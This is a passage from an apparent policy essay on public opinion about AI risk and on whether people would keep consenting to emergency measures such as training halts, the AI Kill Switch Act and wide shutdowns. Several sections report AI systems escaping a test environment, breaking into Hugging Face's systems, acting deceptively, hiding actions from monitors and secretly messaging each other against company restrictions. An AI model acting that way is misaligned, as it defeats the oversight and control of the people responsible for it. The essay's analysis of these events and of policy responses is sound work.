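| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Fortune, published 8 October | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

Only the two Annenberg rows use the same question, and both come from before September, so the table doesn't show whether the apparent split in the last two rows opened after Trump spoke. The gap over "very serious" risks may be older, since asking about the strongest level of worry can divide people who would all say they were somewhat worried.

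The change in views on the pace of AI is more suggestive. About two-thirds of Republicans told YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast, compared with about half in AP-NORC's autumn poll, while the figure for Democrats was almost the same in both. The pollsters' methods alone could explain this only if they affected Republicans' answers but not Democrats'. That is possible, but a real change among Republicans seems at least as likely.

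The best repeated question is YouGov's, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race, though the results compare liberals and conservatives instead of parties. In April 2023, 46 percent of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026 among liberals, and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

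So liberals became more afraid, which opened a gap where there had been almost none. Conservatives did not become less afraid, whereas Republicans did during the pandemic. Conservatives' worry might also have risen if Trump had backed the warnings, but the figures don't show whether it would have. They also cover more than three years, so much of the change may have come before September.

Many Republicans were undecided about Trump's approach to AI. *Trump and AI* found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were not sure. Republican politicians were also divided. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow development so that the government could catch up, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida supported state regulation. In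 2020, Republican governors who took Covid-19 seriously had some influence even while Trump played it down.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI by the autumn. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. About a week later, likely voters in the YouGov poll trusted Democrats more, and in October AP-NORC found that few people thought either party had an advantage.

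### Left and right in other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in each country agreed that AI requires regulation. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted how strongly people agreed once the researchers controlled for other differences.

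In a conjoint experiment within the survey, respondents chose between proposals that differed in their goal (safety or innovation), in who would regulate (governments or companies) and in whether regulation would be national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India, and in China it could have been due to chance. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. The agreement of China and the United States would matter most to an international limit, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

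The experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, not a halt to training new models, and participants were not asked to give anything up. Ideology may matter more for particular uses of AI. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that political orientation was linked to how people in Britain viewed the benefits and drawbacks of various applications.

British fears resemble American ones. In a December YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

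### Little trust in anyone

In a Quinnipiac poll, 24 percent of Americans said they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent said they had none. Semafor reports that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in a Bentley University-Gallup survey. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, though it had been 40 percent in 2023.

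People who distrust companies have a reason to want the government to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. But they may not expect the government to regulate it well. In Fox News polls, 39 percent of voters in 2023 and 36 percent in January 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

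Support for AI regulation is broad even though trust in government is low, and Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that the two are largely unrelated. But survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI needs rules. Trust could matter more if a government asked people to accept slower growth or worse products because of a danger that only officials and companies had seen.

AI company executives have been among the most prominent people to warn that AI could be catastrophic, so people who doubt their reassurances may doubt these warnings too.

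### An account of a break-in

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, gives some evidence of this. To find a persuasive case for AI safety rules, Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script, so researchers could see which passages they liked.

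The first script cited warnings from three heads of AI companies: Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable effect and that dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

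Under the earlier decision rule, a concrete event can raise a distrustful person's own estimate of the risk, while an executive's warning hardly affects it. Participants still had to believe the account of the event, but not an executive's forecast.

The focus groups cannot show how large the effect is. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to hear the executives or the incident, so the second groups may have been easier to persuade. The scripts also differed in other ways, since the second admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and claimed that AI was dehumanising rather than that it made people dumber. A few small groups cannot represent conservatives in general, and nobody checked whether the participants were still worried a month later. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to randomly assign several thousand people to hear one account or the other, then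 question them again after they had heard the other side.

People may support milder rules without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed government measures, such as incident reporting and a way for companies to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

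### Last of 13 issues

Few voters treat AI as a priority. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6 percent of voters put it among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought human extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, and only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and did rank it that high. So most of the voters who gave AI priority did not think extinction likely, and presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

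The alarm in September did not obviously change this. AI came last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters that month (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new AI organisation launched by the politician Alex Bores had commissioned the poll and had no reason to want that result. In June, people in Britain most often chose the cost of living (88 percent), the health service (78 percent) and the economy (70 percent) as among the most important issues facing the country (Office for National Statistics, 2026).

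AI may move up the list through its effect on these other concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Three-quarters of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that does not show that they would change their own vote because of it.

Averages can also stay stable while individuals change their minds. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for new data centres in their area, so many people gave a different answer the second time.

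Overall opposition to data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two surveys. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. Among Republicans, opposition to local data centres rose from 39 to 54 percent, even though Trump has championed them. Residents can see a data centre going up and check their own electricity bills, so they depend less on what a politician tells them.

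## Would the public keep consenting to an emergency restriction on AI?

American voters have begun to restrict AI at the ballot box, passing 46 of 47 measures limiting data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Those measures imposed little on most voters and concerned visible buildings, whereas an emergency restriction on AI itself would concern a danger people could not see. No government has yet kept such a restriction in force long enough to learn how the public reacts, so any forecast must be inferred from other emergencies.

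### Proposals in Washington and California

In April 2026, an op-ed in The Progressive complained that nobody had proposed legislation for an AI crisis. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to be shut down. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for stricter state laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

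| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Trigger | Time limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Anyone developing advanced AI | None needed once the bill is law | Ban on superintelligence is permanent; pause lasts until a new federal agency has rules and a review process | The new agency, advised by a board of experts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | A serious incident that DHS determines has occurred | None for a shutdown order | Report to Congress, appeal to DHS, review by a federal court |
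| California recommendations | All AI developers | An emergency, in the case of a shutdown | None announced | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a serious incident broadly. The definition covers unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, but also a system hiding its actions from monitoring software, which might harm nobody. It excludes incidents during testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the law might not have covered it.

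California's legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom vetoed a kill switch in 2024 and revived the idea after this year's incidents, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing* (2026). Congress could limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, contains its own emergency shutdown power, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2*, but as introduced it would also bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers.

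In early December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that the speech had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. The pause bill had not moved since September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, could veto it. Even a president who wanted to act might lack the authority. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that existing emergency laws give the president no legal basis for vetting AI models before release.

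### A halt to training new models

A halt to training would need broad public consent, but only a few companies would have to comply. In the first week, most people would probably notice nothing except the news, with shareholders the main exception. Chatbots would still work, and nobody would have to stay at home or carry anything.

An emergency halt might also cover AI models already in use. The official summary of Sanders and Casar's pause bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might decide that some current models meet this definition. The new agency would then have to supervise their destruction, and people who had supported a pause on future models would lose a tool they used at work.

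By the sixth month, AI companies and data centre builders would probably have cut jobs, and their executives would be saying so on television. Users would still have noticed little. This could change by the second year if Chinese developers had kept developing AI and their products had become noticeably better. Americans could then download a foreign model, as some TikTok users moved to Xiaohongshu. The government would have to either let domestic companies lose customers or block the foreign products, and blocking them would extend a rule that had applied to a few companies to everybody.

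The earlier decision rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Social pressure and penalties don't apply, because an ordinary voter has nothing to comply with. Suppose a voter values the halt at 7.5, and the burden it places on them starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 a month as foreign products pull ahead. The voter withdraws consent after 13 months, or after less than six if their belief in the danger has halved. If an agreement with China slows the rise to 0.1 a month, even the voter whose belief has halved consents for more than two years. The numbers are invented, but on this reasoning an agreement could do more to maintain consent than any amount of persuasion at home.

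Some heads of AI companies have made their support depend on such an agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. This is Levi's contingent consent among companies instead of citizens. The executives risk little by offering such support while nobody expects the condition to be met, but having offered it, they would find it awkward to campaign against a halt that did bind their rivals.

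It is uncertain whether China would agree. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities are extending their national emergency framework, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI, but are still developing the mechanisms for prevention and warning. The Chinese government therefore seems to take the danger seriously, but it may still be unwilling to stop.

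### Withdrawing a model people already use

A government might instead withdraw one model after an incident, as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would then have five days to decide, while the model stayed off. During that week, users would probably hear the government call the model dangerous, and its maker might dispute this.

They would have little information to help them choose. The company would have to tell users about the order and how it affected them, but the bill does not require it to explain the incident. DHS would have to report to Congress, though not necessarily in public, and freedom of information laws would not cover the confidential material that companies handed over. Most individual users could switch to a rival chatbot, much as Italian programmers could keep using GitHub Copilot in 2023. Businesses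 that had built their products around the model would find it harder to switch, although DHS could let them use an earlier version.

The order might also come late. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its AI agents had broken the company's restrictions and were sending each other secret messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have another 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so about a month could pass before DHS learned of it. People who had used the model without trouble during that month might find the sudden urgency hard to believe.

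By the sixth month, public consent would probably depend on the kind of incident that had prompted the order. If people had died, their families and the press would keep reminding the public why the order existed. If the model had hidden its actions from a monitor, nobody outside the company and the government might ever see the evidence, and the order would look much like an orange terrorism alert. A company that disagreed would have 60 days to challenge the order in federal court. A lawsuit might reveal some of the facts, though the TikTok case showed that judges can uphold a law without anyone testing the secret evidence.

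In the second year, few people would still care about that model. Their opinion of the first order would matter mainly for how they responded to the next one. After several shutdowns with no published reason, people could start to treat shutdowns as false alarms, especially if the companies kept calling them that.

### Switching off AI services or computing

None of the three proposals clearly provides for a wide shutdown of AI services or the computers that run them. A Kill Switch order would apply only to the company that had the incident. California's power could reach further, depending on how the legislature writes it. Still, a government might attempt a wide shutdown if, for example, it thought a dangerous model had copied itself into many data centres.

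Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a milder restriction on computing, a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. It would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Existing data centres would keep running, so the public would lose little at first. The effects would resemble those of a training halt, except that existing services might also become slow or expensive as demand grew.

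A wide shutdown would feel more like a lockdown. In the first week, programmers would lose their AI coding assistants, companies would lose the systems that answer their customers, and many small businesses would have no substitute. If the public had just seen a catastrophe, people would probably support the shutdown strongly out of fear, as they did lockdowns in March 2020. Without a catastrophe, the government would be asking people to lose income with only its word that the threat was real.

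The shutdown would also need mass compliance, unlike the milder measures. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), and people can use a VPN to reach services abroad. Police could close the big data centres but could hardly search every office. Like wartime petrol rationing, the shutdown would depend on most people cooperating and believing that others were too.

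By the sixth month, hospitals, power companies and the armed forces would presumably have exemptions, and other employers would be asking for them. Americans jeered at the congressmen who obtained unlimited petrol in 1942, and they would probably resent a bank that kept its AI while the accountant next door went without. Compensation would help, if the British experiment on lockdowns is a guide. Consent seems unlikely to last into a second year unless people could see that the danger was still there. More likely, the government would have narrowed the shutdown by then to particular models or uses.

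### Would support for a halt last?

The argument that the public would keep consenting is much stronger for a training halt than for the other measures. Most Americans already want AI development to slow down, and few of them would have to do anything to comply. They also distrust AI company leaders, so a chief executive who complained about the halt would get little public sympathy.

A government could add that it was holding the companies to their own promises. Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders argues that the companies have done nothing meaningful to back up these commitments.

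Yet support for a restriction can fade even among people who lose nothing by it, as support for a TikTok ban did among people who did not use the app. Distrust of AI companies might even speed up a decline in support for restricting AI, because much of the evidence about dangerous models comes from those companies.

Secrecy can extend to the rules themselves. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI, and a framework for reviewing models followed. Conner (2026) complains in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered. The government may have good reasons to keep a method of attack secret, but it is harder to see why it should hide which products it reviews.

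Party conflict seems a more immediate threat to consent. The Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party, but the day after they introduced it, a conservative outlet ran Charles's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), with a headline claiming the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". That line may please Democrats, but it gives Republicans a partisan reason to doubt the warning in the same announcement. From January, any new restriction will probably start in a Democratic Congress and need a Republican president's signature. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, which may also be its best chance of staying bipartisan.

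The public would see no disaster whether an AI halt worked or the danger was never real. A government that lifts a pandemic lockdown too early sees cases rise within weeks and can bring the rules back. A government that lifted an AI halt too early might get no such signal, or might get it too late. Opponents could therefore cite every month without a disaster as a reason to end the halt, while supporters would have no equivalent of rising case numbers to show them.

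These arguments suggest that a halt would start with broad support and keep it for at least some months. By the second year, it would probably need published evidence, an agreement with China or another visible incident to keep that support. A halt that one party had imposed over the other's objections might not last that long.

### Emergency powers before an emergency

Some critics worry more that the public would consent too easily than that its consent would fade. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that growing fear of an AI catastrophe may make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that American presidents have too often tried to turn such powers into unlimited authority. Both pieces appear on the website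 of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but people who aren't libertarians share these worries. Many people who want AI restricted also distrust the president who would use the powers.

The Brownstone Institute, founded by opponents of COVID-19 lockdowns, goes further. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, it warns of permanent emergency government, with central control over computing, research and information. It argues that lawsuits, competition and reputation restrain private companies, however imperfectly, while a government trying to prevent a catastrophe gets weaker feedback on its mistakes. The point about feedback is good, since officials can always credit their own measures when nothing happens. But lawsuits restrain companies mainly by making them pay for harm afterwards, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that the sponsors of these bills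 fear.

Frazier's objection applies to some of the proposals more than others. The Kill Switch Act requires DHS to find that an incident has already occurred, so DHS could not act on fear alone, although an incident could be as minor as a model concealing something. The pause bill requires no incident, but Congress would have to debate and pass it, and a president could not start the pause by proclamation. California's proposed shutdown power is the most vulnerable to the objection for now, because so much depends on how legislators define an emergency.

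Lisa Klaassen and Frazier make a more practical complaint in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), arguing that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The best time for legislators to settle these questions is before a crisis, since governments tend to cut hearings and consultation during one. An end date or an independent review would answer part of Frazier's objection, although the evidence that such features win public support is thin.

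The usual reply to Frazier is that waiting for visible harm may mean acting too late. Newsom said that California was not waiting "until it is too late". Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but would "rather be safe than sorry". On its own, this reply could justify any restriction, because somebody can always imagine a bad enough danger.

The disagreement depends largely on whether smaller accidents would come first. Suppose that four out of five routes to an AI catastrophe would begin with an accident visible enough, and early enough, for the government to act in time. Waiting for visible harm would then address up to 80 percent of the risk without restricting anyone's freedom in the meantime. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand might accept the remaining risk, but someone who puts it at one in ten probably would not. If only one route in five began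 with such an accident, waiting would be a much worse choice for both of them.

### What people concluded from COVID-19

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (May 2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that AI would be much safer if it improved gradually rather than quickly, unless institutions became more competent first. Many of her colleagues thought that gradual improvement, which they call a slow takeoff, would be safer because people would have time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had the same chances with COVID-19 and wasted many of them. Most had not applied the lessons of SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. Many lost weeks in February 2020 when they could have been buying equipment and preparing tests, and in March some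 commentators were still comparing the virus to flu.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response to the pandemic had been poor but thought the comparison misleading. COVID-19 gave governments many new problems at once, whereas Shah expected fewer surprises from AI and more time to make decisions. Developers could also prevent a dangerous AI system from ever existing, which nobody can do with a natural virus.

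The events of 2026 partly support each of them. Politicians did notice the warning signs. Lieu had a draft of the Kill Switch Act about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, and Newsom changed his mind about a kill switch. But the Act was still in committee at the end of November, more than four months after its introduction, and AI companies had kept releasing new models. Shah's point about prevention also seems right, and it is the main reason a training halt could burden the public so much less than a lockdown did. His expectation of more time seems less reliable, given how quickly the incidents accumulated over the summer.

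Krakovna and Shah mostly discussed whether governments and experts would act in time, and neither dealt at length with whether the public would keep consenting. During the pandemic, most people put up with far heavier burdens than a training halt would impose, and for longer than some officials had expected. That is encouraging, but the pandemic is a poor precedent in one respect, because people could eventually see what the virus did.

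### A secret weakness in encryption

Officials might also have to ask people to act on a danger whose details they could not publish. Suppose an AI model discovered a serious weakness in the encryption that protects bank accounts and medical records, and the government urged everyone to switch quickly to a newer kind. Without the details, cryptographers could not judge for themselves how serious the weakness was and would have to take the government's word for it.

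Officials would have a better reason for secrecy than they usually had with terrorism alerts, because publishing the weakness could show criminals how to exploit it. But in the United States the warning would probably come from the National Security Agency, whose work also includes breaking codes. Documents leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to believe that the agency had deliberately weakened an encryption standard, so some of the specialists whose cooperation it would need might suspect its motives.

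Such a warning would require almost nothing of the general public. Banks, hospitals and software companies would have to do the work, and their customers might have to install an update. Public consent would therefore matter much less than in a wide AI shutdown. Officials would mainly have to convince managers to pay to replace systems that seemed to work well, even though the managers wouldn't know what was wrong with them.

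Officials could let a group of independent cryptographers inspect the evidence in private and say publicly whether the urgency is justified, much as the Baruch committee did with rubber. If the switch to new encryption succeeded, most people would notice nothing, as happened at the start of 2000. But this danger would be easier to verify afterward than a foiled plot or an AI model that nobody trained. Once few systems depended on the old encryption, the government could publish the weakness, and anyone with the right training could check whether it had been real.
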